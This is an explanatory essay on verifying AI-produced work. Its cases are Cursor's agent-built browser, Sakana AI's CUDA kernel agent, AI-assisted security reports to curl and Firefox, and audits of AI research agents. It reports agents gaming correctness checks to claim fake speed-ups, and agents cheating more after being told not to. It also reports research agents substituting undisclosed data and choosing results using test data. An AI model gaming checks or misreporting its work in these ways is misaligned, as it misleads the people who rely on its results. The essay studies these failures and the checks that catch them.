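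The critic proposed that, at a minimum, the browser should compile and display a trivial web page. The critic conceded that Cursor had not literally promised more than progress, but most people who saw the video would have assumed that they could run the browser. The video was evidence that some version had displayed some pages, but viewers could not tell from it whether the published code was that version.

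Willison then tried the browser himself. Cursor had added build instructions by 19 January, and he got a working window after five commands (Willison, 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own site was readable, but a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. He was impressed. The trial showed that there was a working browser and gave a much better idea of its quality than the line count had.

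Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, answered the criticism in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). He said the browser was meant for studying how many agents can work together, not for production use. At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once and made, he believed, thousands of commits an hour. Requiring every commit to compile would have slowed them down, so Lin let them introduce small errors that other agents soon fixed. He said the number of errors stayed stable.

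Lin's reply accounts for much of what the critic found. At 2,000 commits an hour, the latest 100 would cover three minutes of work, so if the agents were still working at close to that pace, the failed builds don't show that the browser had never compiled. But the announcement should still have named a working revision, which would have taken one line of text. If a few errors are always present, an outsider has little chance of finding a working revision by luck.

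The interview also revealed details that the video had not shown. The agents had switched off JavaScript, which many modern websites depend on, because their own engine for it was unfinished. They had also used existing libraries, including Taffy, which arranges the elements of a page, and QuickJS, a JavaScript engine. Lin had not told them how much to write themselves. Willison had taken the drawing errors as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine. That seems right, but "from scratch" was still too strong a description.

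### A million lines against twenty thousand

A line count measures how much code there is, not how well it works. It can rise because the software does more, but also because agents duplicate code or copy in somebody else's library. Extra lines mainly mean more work for a reviewer. Readers could conclude from the million lines that the agents had kept producing code for a week, but the failed builds showed that they could conclude little else.

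The critic, embedding-shapes, was annoyed by the publicity and built a second browser in three days with a single agent, OpenAI's Codex. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) puts it at 20,000 lines, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's. Like Cursor's, the smaller browser is written in Rust. It uses no outside Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system to draw text and images.

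The developer released it as a ready-to-run, one-megabyte program, so reviewers didn't have to compile anything. Willison downloaded it and opened his own site in it, as he had with Cursor's browser. Everything was in the right place and the colours looked good, but one image was missing, apparently because of an intermittent bug.

The same person tried the same site in both browsers and found both mostly correct, with different faults. The line counts differed by a factor of 80, which would not have suggested such similar results. However, one site uses only a small part of any browser, and Cursor's may well support features that the smaller one lacks. The projects also had different aims, since Cursor was testing the coordination of agents.

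## Speed-up figures that did not hold: Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

Unlike a line count, a speed-up measures a real benefit, but the figure comes from a program that times the work and checks the output, and that program can be wrong. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that writes programs for GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Clark's *Import AI 401* quotes the company's claim of speed-ups "as high as 10—100x". Within days, outsiders found that at least one of the programs reported as fastest was slower than the standard one.

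A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Most AI researchers write their models with PyTorch, a software library that comes with ready-made kernels. A specialist can sometimes write a faster kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, but few people have the skill.

Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, tested the agent on KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch tasks. Of these, 100 are basic operations, 100 are short combinations of operations, and 50 are whole neural networks. The agent worked on each task in four steps:

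1. Language models translated the PyTorch code into a CUDA kernel.
2. A measuring program ran the kernel and compared its output with PyTorch's. If the two differed by more than a small tolerance, the models received a summary of the error and tried again.
3. The models proposed new kernels in batches of four, after seeing up to five earlier kernels that had passed, sorted from slowest to fastest.
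4. The fastest kernel that passed became the result.

The speed-up is a simple ratio:

speed-up = running time of the standard program / running time of the new kernel

If PyTorch takes 6 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 4, the speed-up is 1.5. A value below 1 means the new kernel is slower. The speed-up is meaningful only if the output is correct, because a kernel that exits without computing anything would get an enormous speed-up.

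Lange and colleagues reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times. They reported speed-ups of 50 times or more for a few tasks, the highest being 128.5 times.

### Mean, median and maximum

The announcement's "10 to 100 times" and the paper's 1.52 describe the same set of results. To see how that can happen, suppose an agent works on ten tasks and gets speed-ups of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.8 and 100. Somebody then discovers that the last kernel did not perform its task, and that a correct version runs at a third of the standard speed.

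| Summary | With the false 100 | With 0.33 in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 100 | 1.8 |
| Mean | 11.1 | 1.13 |
| Geometric mean | 1.79 | 1.01 |
| Median | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| Median of the tasks at 1.0 or above | 1.45 | 1.4 |

The maximum describes one task, so one false result can determine it. The mean is nearly as sensitive to a false result. The median, or middle value, barely changes, but readers can't tell from it that anything was wrong. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten values. It suits ratios because a kernel that doubles the speed and one that halves it have a geometric mean of 1, whereas their ordinary mean is 1.25.

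The last row of the table corresponds to Sakana's 1.52, which is the median over only the 186 successful tasks. The median over all 250 tasks was 1.34. The paper reports both figures, but its abstract gives only the higher one.

### How outsiders found the fault

One user on X reran a kernel that Sakana had listed as 150 times faster than PyTorch's and found it ran three times slower. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch story, reports the same slowdown and a post by Lucas Beyer of OpenAI, who blamed a subtle error in Sakana's code. If the user's measurement is right, the published figure was too high by a factor of 450.

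The results also changed depending on whether testers ran the kernel before or after the standard program. A kernel that really computes its answer should give the same answer in either order, so this suggested a fault in the check. The measuring program could accept a kernel that had not done the computation. The agent had not written the measuring program, but its kernels could affect whether the check worked, so the check was not independent in the sense used here.

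The search probably made the problem worse. A kernel that skips the work looks like the fastest correct one, so the agent would keep it and show it to the models as the best example to learn from. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that other agents, once they had found a shortcut on a task, tended to reuse it in later attempts.

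Sakana had published about 30,000 of the agent's kernels with the paper, which is probably why strangers could find the fault so quickly.

### The apology and the revised results

Sakana admitted the fault in a statement that Hackster.io added to its article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company wrote that the system had avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases" and had found other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised to its readers and promised to revise the paper and results. An amended version of the paper credits a user called main_horse with helping to identify the fault, and says it affected "a small percentage of cases". This version still includes the 186 tasks and the median speed-up of 1.52.

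The project page now has the title of a September 2025 paper, Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, and its abstract no longer mentions speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. In the paper, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the agent on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. They describe some of the excluded results as "fake speedups of 50-120x". Because this was a new run with newer models, it does not show how many of the original 186 results were false.

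Sakana AI also built a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel under several conditions. The best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's on this benchmark, but some of these gains depended on input size. Kernels for two simple operations lost speed on sizes the agent had not tuned them for, while a kernel for part of an image-recognition network kept its advantage.

Hari and colleagues at Nvidia provide the closest thing to an outside review of the original kernels. They chose 59 KernelBench tasks that matter for language models and had a language model inspect Sakana's fastest passing kernel for each, moving to the next fastest if it rejected one. It found an acceptable kernel for 52 tasks, though 24 of these kernels had minor faults. The geometric mean speed-up of the 52 kernels was 1.13.

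This figure isn't directly comparable with 1.52, because it covers different tasks and uses a different kind of average. The reviewers also relied on Sakana's own timings and compared Sakana's agent with their own. Still, both follow-ups suggest that the agent achieved modest gains on typical tasks, and that the claimed speed-up of 10 to 100 times was not representative of those tasks.

### Checking whether a claimed speed is possible

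The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, recommends comparing every claimed time with what the chip could physically achieve. A GPU can do only so many calculations a second and move only so much data, so the shortest possible time is:

minimum time = max( calculations / peak calculation rate, bytes moved / peak memory speed )

The lab works this out for multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers on an Nvidia H100, with each number stored in two bytes:

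- The multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion calculations. At the chip's peak of 990 trillion a second, they need at least 0.138 milliseconds.
- The chip has to read two tables and write one, which comes to 3 × 4,096² × 2, or about 100 million bytes. At 3.35 trillion bytes a second, this needs about 0.03 milliseconds.

The larger figure is the limit, so any kernel that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds has not done the full multiplication. A reviewer can use this limit to calculate the largest possible speed-up. If the standard program takes 0.2 milliseconds, a correct kernel can be at most 0.2/0.138, or 1.45, times as fast, so a claim of 10 times must be false.

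The limit has to be based on the work the task requires, not on the standard program's method. One of Sakana's large speed-ups, about 57 times, was for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, a table of numbers that is zero everywhere except along its diagonal. This task only requires rescaling each row of the other table, which takes about 17 million multiplications at this size. A standard program that treats the diagonal matrix like any other spends nearly all its time multiplying by zero. The speed-up may be real, but it would mostly reflect the inefficiency of the standard program.

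The check catches only extreme claims. In the example above, a kernel that skipped part of the work and took 0.15 milliseconds would pass. Hari and colleagues flagged any kernel more than 10% faster than the physical limit, but few false results were that fast. They caught many more by having a language model compare the code with a description of the required work. Without their full set of checks, the geometric mean speed-up of one GPT-5.2 agent would have been 5.34 instead of 2.85. Telling the agents not to cheat did not reliably stop them. Flagged attempts by one version of a GPT-5-mini agent rose from 50 to 95 after the researchers added such an instruction.

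KernelBench v0.1 also repairs the tasks, some of which had the same answer for every input. For example, one pattern converts a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1 and then takes their average, which depends only on the length of the list. A kernel can return that constant without using the numbers and still pass a test of its output. Sakana's highest figure, 128.5, came from a task that seems to have a similar flaw. It shifts groups of numbers so that each group averages zero and then takes the mean, so with the usual starting settings the answer is about zero for any input.

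Other tasks were too short to time properly. One took 0.013 milliseconds, and starting the kernel can take up most of that. If start-up took 0.010 milliseconds, a kernel that did the actual work twice as fast would show a speed-up of only 1.13 times. The lab enlarged this task until it took about 7 milliseconds and added more varied test inputs. It still advises inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand because new ways around the checks keep appearing.

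### A card that discloses how a score came about

A score can also mislead when every kernel is genuine. *CUDA Beaver* (Li, Fazzini and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 213 broken GPU programs to repair. The models often replaced a fast but faulty program with a simple, slow one that passed the tests. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 55.5% of tasks when any correct repair counted, but on 15.5% when the repair also had to run at least 1.5 times as fast as a reference program.

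Li and colleagues therefore treat a score as a function of the model, the set of tasks and the protocol, and propose an evaluation card that discloses the protocol beside each reported score. They varied four settings one at a time:

| Setting | Usual value | GPT-5.4's scores as the setting varied |
|---|---|---|
| Required speed, relative to the reference program | 0.7 | 15.5–55.5% |
| Use of the five attempts | In sequence, with feedback after each | 29.1% in sequence, 34.7% as separate attempts |
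| Feedback on errors | Detailed, sorted by type of error | 29.1–43.7% |
| Earlier attempts the model can see | The last four | 29.1–33.3% |

The settings can change the ranking too. Qwen3.6-Plus came second of six models when the attempts ran in sequence, but fifth when they were separate. A company could choose the arrangement that suited its model, and a reader without the card would not know it had done so.

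Such a card would make scores easier to compare, as it would for pass rates on software repairs. It would not have exposed the flaw in Sakana's evaluation, because a team can accurately describe a protocol whose correctness check doesn't work.

### What makes a speed-up reviewable

A speed-up figure needs a named baseline because PyTorch can run a model's code as written or compile it first, which often makes it faster. On KernelBench's 50 whole networks, Sakana's median speed-up was 1.29 against ordinary PyTorch but 0.92 against the compiled version, so switching on the compiler would typically have given faster code than using Sakana's.

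TechCrunch reported the claim as one about training AI models, but the paper had measured only the forward pass, in which a model computes its output, and not the further calculations that training requires. Even a real hundredfold speed-up of one operation would make a model only about 5% faster if that operation took 5% of the model's running time.

The number of attempts matters because people usually report the best one. *CudaForge* (2025), another kernel-writing system, reports the fastest correct kernel among all its candidates for each task. Suppose that 40 kernels are all as fast as the standard program, but that each timing varies randomly with a standard deviation of 5%. The fastest timing would give an apparent speed-up of about 1.12. Timing the chosen kernel again removes this bias. Sakana's paper reports 40 kernels per task, but its archive holds an average of 122, presumably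 from several experiments, so a reader cannot easily tell how many attempts produced a given result.

The report should also show the spread, both between tasks and between repeated timings of the same kernel. Li and colleagues started each kernel ten more times where they could. The standard deviation was typically 0.8% of the mean, but it exceeded 3% for about a quarter of the kernels, so a speed-up of 1.05 would be convincing for the typical kernel but doubtful for some others.

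Results for an agent like this should include its failures as well as its successes. Of the 30,615 kernels in Sakana's archive, 13,134 did not run or gave wrong answers, even by the faulty check, and 8,690 (about 28%) were faster than ordinary PyTorch. Someone who plans to use such an agent needs to know how often it produces a faster kernel, as well as how fast the best ones are.

Finally, the reviewer needs the kernel, the measuring program, the inputs and the software versions. Hari and colleagues used a much newer version of PyTorch than Sakana had, and they note that this alone can change the baseline's speed. With the code, a reviewer can run the kernel before the standard program as well as after it, and on an input size the agent did not choose.

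## Security bug reports: curl and Firefox

Outsiders could rerun Sakana's kernels, but people who receive reports of security flaws often get only text. In 2025 and 2026, two widely used open-source projects, curl and Mozilla's Firefox web browser, received many AI-assisted reports. curl is a tool and library for transferring data over the internet. It has an estimated 30 billion installations and a security team of seven. The team first struggled with polished reports of flaws that did not exist. It then received so many sound reports that it refused all reports for a month, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. Firefox's engineers, by contrast, asked one sender to submit its findings in bulk.

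### What a maintainer has to establish

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to harm somebody. A maintainer who receives a vulnerability report has to find out whether the program does what the reporter describes, whether that is a fault or documented behaviour, and whether an attacker could benefit from it. In *The pressure* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, lists the work that follows: judging how serious the flaw is, writing a patch, finding out when the bug first appeared and writing a public advisory, all while corresponding with the reporter.

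It can be hard to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug even when everyone agrees on the facts. In 2022, a reporter found that a server could send curl into an endless loop by closing a connection partway through a message. The reporter disagreed with Stenberg, who decided this was only a bug because a server can always stall a transfer by sending nothing. The loop therefore seriously affected only programs that already let transfers run forever.

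False reports take time because a maintainer can confirm a flaw by seeing it happen once, but has to read all the relevant code to rule one out. In December 2023, a stranger reported that part of curl could write past the end of its allotted memory. The report was in good English and included a proposed fix, which repaired nothing. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes, found nothing and asked where the fault was. He closed the report that afternoon, after several rounds of invented answers from the reporter. Crude reports had rarely taken him much time, but this one looked better than most first reports, partly because it included a fix.

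Stenberg (2025) estimates in *Death by a thousand slops* that each security report to curl occupies three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each. That adds up to 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report, and some team members may have only three hours a week for curl.

### The end of curl's rewards

From 2019, curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. It uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. About a fifth of the reports in the first half of that year were obviously AI-written rubbish. Stenberg suspected that AI had misled many of the other reporters too, and wondered whether researchers had already found the easy flaws.

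Some reporters sent fabricated evidence. In May 2025, one claimed to have found an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages. The report included a proof of concept (a demonstration that the attack works), setup instructions, and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, relates that Stenberg spent far too long on the report before discovering that the function it named did not exist in curl and the debugger session was fake. Pasted output, like an agent's closing message, is only a claim about what happened, and a proof of concept becomes evidence when the maintainer runs it.

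The curl team asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but reporters stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts. Brockmeier gives the rewards as $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg thought this explained why so many people sent reports in the hope of being paid. He ended the payments on 31 January 2026. Code contributions had caused no similar trouble, because around 200 automated jobs check each one before a person spends time on it. The team had no such automated checks for written security claims.

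### From March 2026: better reports, and more of them

The number of reports fell in February, but the end of the rewards may not have been the only reason, because the team had also moved reporting to a different website. In March, the team returned to HackerOne, its previous platform, still without paying. The reports were now much better. In April, Stenberg said that 15–16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities and that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. By late May, the team was getting more than one a day. Nearly every reporter used AI, as many had when the reports were worse.

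Better reports could still overstate their findings. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. Somebody with access ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent the curl team the results. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low in severity. Three others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug.

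"Confirmed" meant that the model had checked its finding by rereading the source code. A reproducible test case would not have settled whether the three findings about documented behavior were bugs, because running it would only have shown curl behaving as documented. To judge those findings, the maintainers had to know what the software was supposed to do.

The Mythos review also described about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. But its single confirmed vulnerability was a poor guide to how many remained. The release that followed in June fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for curl, including one that was 25 years old, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026).

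On 5 November, the team received a larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities. This time the reports came with reproducible test cases, and many included a suggested patch. According to Stenberg's post *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team judged that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the flaw it described.

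| Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 415 reports under the bounty, up to January 2024 | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| First half of 2025, about two a week | About 5% | Not published | Not published |
| 2026, before the November batch | 15–16% (April figure) | About 43% | About 40% |
| Anthropic's 45 findings, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The share of confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026 only returned to its old level. The larger change was that many more of the other reports now described a real bug. In the November batch, 41 of the 45 findings were real bugs. The 11% is not quite comparable with the earlier figures, because the team had begun to reject far-fetched cases that it would once have classed as minor vulnerabilities.

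### When the reports are right

Sound reports are easier to accept but create more work afterwards. At two reports a week and a 5% confirmation rate, the curl team would confirm one vulnerability about every ten weeks. At seven reports a week and a 15% rate, it would confirm about one a week. Each confirmed vulnerability needs a patch, an advisory and a history of the affected versions. By November 2026, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg, almost as many as the bug bounty had produced in nearly seven years.

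Security reports took priority over everything else. When the team stopped accepting them in July, its members returned to waiting contributions and neglected parts of the code. Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since 26 October, the team has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Attackers can also read those reports, and the team accepts that risk only for flaws it considers minor.

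Long reports add to the work of reviewing. One report in December 2025 was 736 lines long, and Stenberg complained in his weekly email that AI nearly always makes reports much longer than they need to be. He now asks reporters to begin with a few sentences of their own on what the problem is and what harm it does. He argues that anyone who can't write them doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it. This seems a sensible test, and it takes an honest reporter very little effort.

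### Firefox: crashing inputs in bulk

Anthropic's work on Firefox began as a test of its model Claude Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude reported a memory fault after searching the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs code embedded in web pages, for 20 minutes. One researcher reproduced the fault on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox, and two colleagues also confirmed it. They then sent Mozilla a description and a patch that Claude had written. By that time, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the program.

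Anthropic's researchers checked a few more by hand and discussed them with Mozilla. Mozilla then encouraged them to send everything in bulk without validating each case, even when they were unsure whether a crash mattered for security. This was most likely because Mozilla could do the checking with less effort. Its engineers could run an input on their own copy of Firefox, and they knew better than Anthropic which crashes were dangerous. They also had long experience with fuzzing, an automated technique that feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it crash. Waiting for Anthropic to validate each case would have delayed the repairs and duplicated work that Mozilla had to do anyway.

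Over two weeks, Claude examined nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. Mozilla identified 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high in severity. In *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, Mozilla counted the other 90 findings as bugs too, although some overlapped with the kind that fuzzing finds. Vulnerabilities made up about 20% of the reports, not far above curl's 15–16%. The clearer difference from curl is that all 112 reports apparently described real bugs.

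Mozilla's engineers named three things that had helped them trust the reports: minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches.

A minimal test case is an input that contains only what is needed to trigger the fault. An engineer can run it on the current version of Firefox to check whether the fault is real. Because the test case is so small, it also narrows down which code is responsible. After the repair, the engineer can add it to the test suite to catch the fault if it returns.

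The proof of concept lets an engineer trace the path from the input to the harmful effect. This helps the engineer work out whether an ordinary web page could trigger the fault and what an attacker might gain, which a crash alone doesn't show.

The engineer can use the candidate patch to test the reporter's explanation of the cause. If the patch stops the crash, the explanation is probably at least close. The engineer can then run the full test suite to check whether the patch breaks anything else. A partly correct patch can still be useful, and Stenberg welcomes one that gets 80% of the way.

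Claude wrote the test cases, so they were not independent in the sense used here. But it had not written Firefox, and the engineers ran the cases on their own copies of the browser. An engineer who sees an unmodified browser crash does not have to trust the reporter about the crash. In the Microsoft experiment, the agents had written both the tests and the demo that the tests ran on.

### Mozilla's own system

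Mozilla had tried AI code review before, with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They read the code without running it, and produced too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale. After fixing Anthropic's first findings, Mozilla built its own system on top of its fuzzing equipment. The method, set out in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, goes roughly like this:

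1. Engineers, helped by automated signals, choose a file or function to examine.
2. An agent on a temporary virtual machine receives the instruction that this code contains a bug, which it should find and reproduce with a test case.
3. The agent runs its test case and drops suspicions that it cannot reproduce.
4. The system compares what remains with known bugs to remove duplicates.
5. Engineers assess each finding, repair the fault and test the repair.

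The third step is important because an agent told that there is a bug is likely to report one, real or not. This step moves the work of dismissing false alarms from people to machines. It probably also discards some real flaws that are hard to trigger, though Mozilla doesn't estimate how many. That is probably a good trade for a team that already has more real bugs than it can comfortably fix.

Some of the test cases need closer inspection because they run on a modified Firefox. The browser handles web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process meant to limit the damage if an attacker takes it over. To look for ways out of the sandbox, the agent is allowed to assume that an attacker already controls it and to change the code that runs inside it, but not anything outside it. A reviewer has to check the modification before accepting the result, because a change outside the sandbox could create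 the flaw that the test then demonstrates.

With Mythos, the system found 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Over 100 people contributed code to the effort.

### Other explanations for the difference

Test cases were only one difference between Firefox's experience and curl's bad year. The models had also improved, the senders were different, and Mozilla had far more staff than curl.

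Better models must explain much of the improvement. Mozilla credits both the models and its techniques for directing them. Because it changed both, its results can't show how much each contributed. In *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos* (Vo, 2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead gives more credit to the system that made the agent prove its claims. But reports to curl also improved within a few months, without a system like Mozilla's to check them first. And Mythos found about 20 ordinary curl bugs, with few false alarms, just by reading the code, so a strong model can produce sound reports without running anything. The two explanations also overlap, because writing a reproducible test case used to be a hard part of reporting a bug and, according to Stenberg, now takes a prompt or two.

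The senders also differed: Anthropic's researchers had checked their first findings carefully and had their company's reputation at stake, while many of curl's reporters were strangers hoping for a reward. The security company Aisle, where skilled people work with AI tools, has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group. Careful senders therefore seem to help. The end of curl's rewards may have driven away some careless ones, but it can't explain the whole recovery. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than two dozen other projects, including the Linux kernel, Python and Django, reported the same trend.

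In November, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, and it gave Mozilla suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mozilla can therefore use findings from OpenAI as well as Anthropic, but the figure doesn't show how reliable OpenAI's reports were, because there is no count of rejected ones.

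Mozilla had the staff to handle the reports, though that does not explain why the reports were correct. Grinstead told Axios that Mozilla had mobilised "as sort of an incident response", with several engineering teams checking findings and writing patches (*Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, 2026). A small project could not have asked for reports in bulk, as Mozilla did. When curl's 45 findings arrived in a single archive, Stenberg submitted them to his colleagues over several days to soften the impact.

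Neither project compared maintainers who had test cases with maintainers who didn't, so there is no measurement of the time test cases save. The argument for them rests on what engineers said and on how the checking works. One event at curl is consistent with that argument. In September, an Anthropic researcher reported the project's most serious flaw in years and included a complete environment for reproducing it. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks. The false report of December 2023 had taken most of a day to dismiss.

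### What a reproducible crash leaves open

A crash alone does not show how severe a flaw is. Mozilla rates certain kinds of memory error as high severity without checking whether an attacker could exploit them, because it would rather overrate a harmless bug than miss a dangerous one, and because this saves its engineers the work of building attacks. Anthropic asked Claude to turn the flaws it had reported into working attacks. Of several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total, two succeeded, both in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's normal protections. A high rating is therefore a reason to fix a bug soon, but it does not show that an attacker could use the bug to take over the browser.

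The curl team asks instead whether the flaw could hurt real users. Many recent reports depend on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, so the test case works but real harm is unlikely. Even experienced maintainers can change their minds. In his weekly email of 18 April 2026, Stenberg wrote that he had confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then decided it was just a bug.

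These different standards make totals hard to compare. Projects give published vulnerabilities a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue, but they need not request one for a flaw they find themselves. Mozilla used to group many internal findings under one number and now publishes a separate advisory for each. In *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. A rise in the count may mean that a project has more flaws, is looking harder for them or has changed how it assigns CVE numbers.

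Duplicate reports are another problem. Two inputs that look different can trigger the same fault, and people who use similar models on the same code tend to find the same flaws. Stenberg has noticed duplicates so alike in their details that people could hardly have written them independently. Test cases help a little, because if the fix for one report also stops the crash in another, the two probably share a cause.

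The maintainer also has to find the right fix. Anthropic recommends checking that the original input no longer triggers the fault and that the test suite still passes, but considers these checks the minimum for a plausible patch. Mozilla asks AI for a patch for every bug, but its engineers usually can't use the code directly. Grinstead explains in TechCrunch's *How Anthropic’s Mythos has rewritten Firefox’s approach to cybersecurity* that they use it as a model for their own fix, which one engineer writes and another reviews. At curl, a few patches in the November batch were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix.

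A fix can also be too narrow. Whenever curl publishes fixes, researchers use AI to search for similar mistakes nearby and for cases the fixes missed. A minimal test case doesn't help with these, because it contains only what is needed to trigger the one fault already found.

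## Research manuscripts with and without logs, code and machine-checked proofs

Referees, the outside experts who review papers for journals and conferences, rarely have a check as quick as a Firefox engineer's, who can test a crash report by running one small file. They usually get the finished text, and sometimes the code. AI agents now write whole papers, and Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah list several that passed peer review at AI conferences and workshops in 2025 in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025). They tested whether an auditor finds more faults in such papers when it also gets the code and the log, a trace of everything the agent did.

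In mathematics, reviewers can get a stronger kind of evidence, a proof that a computer can check step by step. When OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, about 45% came with code for such a check.

### Four faults and a task made to expose them

Luo and colleagues examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that can take a research task, run experiments and write the paper without human help. The AI Scientist v2 comes from Sakana AI, which also made the CUDA Engineer. Both systems mostly do machine-learning research, where a typical paper proposes a method and reports its accuracy on a benchmark. Researchers divide the benchmark's data into three parts. They train the method on the training data, use the validation data to choose between versions, and should use the test data only once, for the final measurement.

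The study looked for four faults:

- The system picks easy benchmarks, so its method looks better than it is.
- Information from the test data gets into the training (data leakage), so the test no longer measures how the method does on unseen data.
- The system has several ways to measure success and reports only the flattering one.
- The system tries many versions on the test data and reports only the one that came out best. Luo and colleagues call this post-hoc selection bias.

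The researchers invented a new task to rule out answers that a model remembered from its training data. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether to accept or reject it. For example, a row might need exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The system has to devise a method that learns the rule from labelled examples. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they could control how hard each dataset was and plant errors in the labels without telling the system.

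### What the two systems did

To test how systems choose benchmarks, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, gave them random five-letter names and had each system choose four. When The AI Scientist v2 was shown the best known accuracy on each dataset, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level. Without those figures, 18.0% did, close to the 20% expected from random choice.

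This preference is not clearly self-serving. When the best known accuracy on a dataset is already high, a new method can score highly but has little room to beat the previous best. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. The researchers shuffled the list each time, so this did not favour easy datasets, but it was a poor way to design an experiment.

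To detect data leakage, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. When 20% of the labels are wrong at random, even a method that has learned the rule perfectly will match only about 80% of them. A result well above 80% therefore means that the method had access to the test labels or that the system measured something else.

Neither system trained on the test data, but in four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported an accuracy of 97% or more, far above the limit of 70% or 80%. In those runs it had made up its own data or used only part of what it was given. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and recorded in its log that it did so for speed. Neither of Agent Laboratory's two papers disclosed the change of data, and some of The AI Scientist v2's papers didn't either. A referee would have seen a method that reached 100% where the best known result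 was 80%.

The test for flattering metrics used two measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes, the other to rows with many different colours. The researchers could make either measure come out lower by planting errors in one kind of row, then check whether a system reported only the higher one. They found no consistent sign of this, though both systems were careless with the instructions. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, even when it was the lower one. The AI Scientist v2 ignored both measures and reported something else in 30–60% of runs, depending on the condition.

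The evidence for selective reporting was much stronger. Each system has a scoring step that selects which experiment to build on or report. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, and had the scoring step choose one. They then reversed the test results, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A sound scoring step would choose the same experiments both times, because it should not use the test results.

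| Experiment chosen, as a share of 200 trials | Original test results | Reversed test results |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
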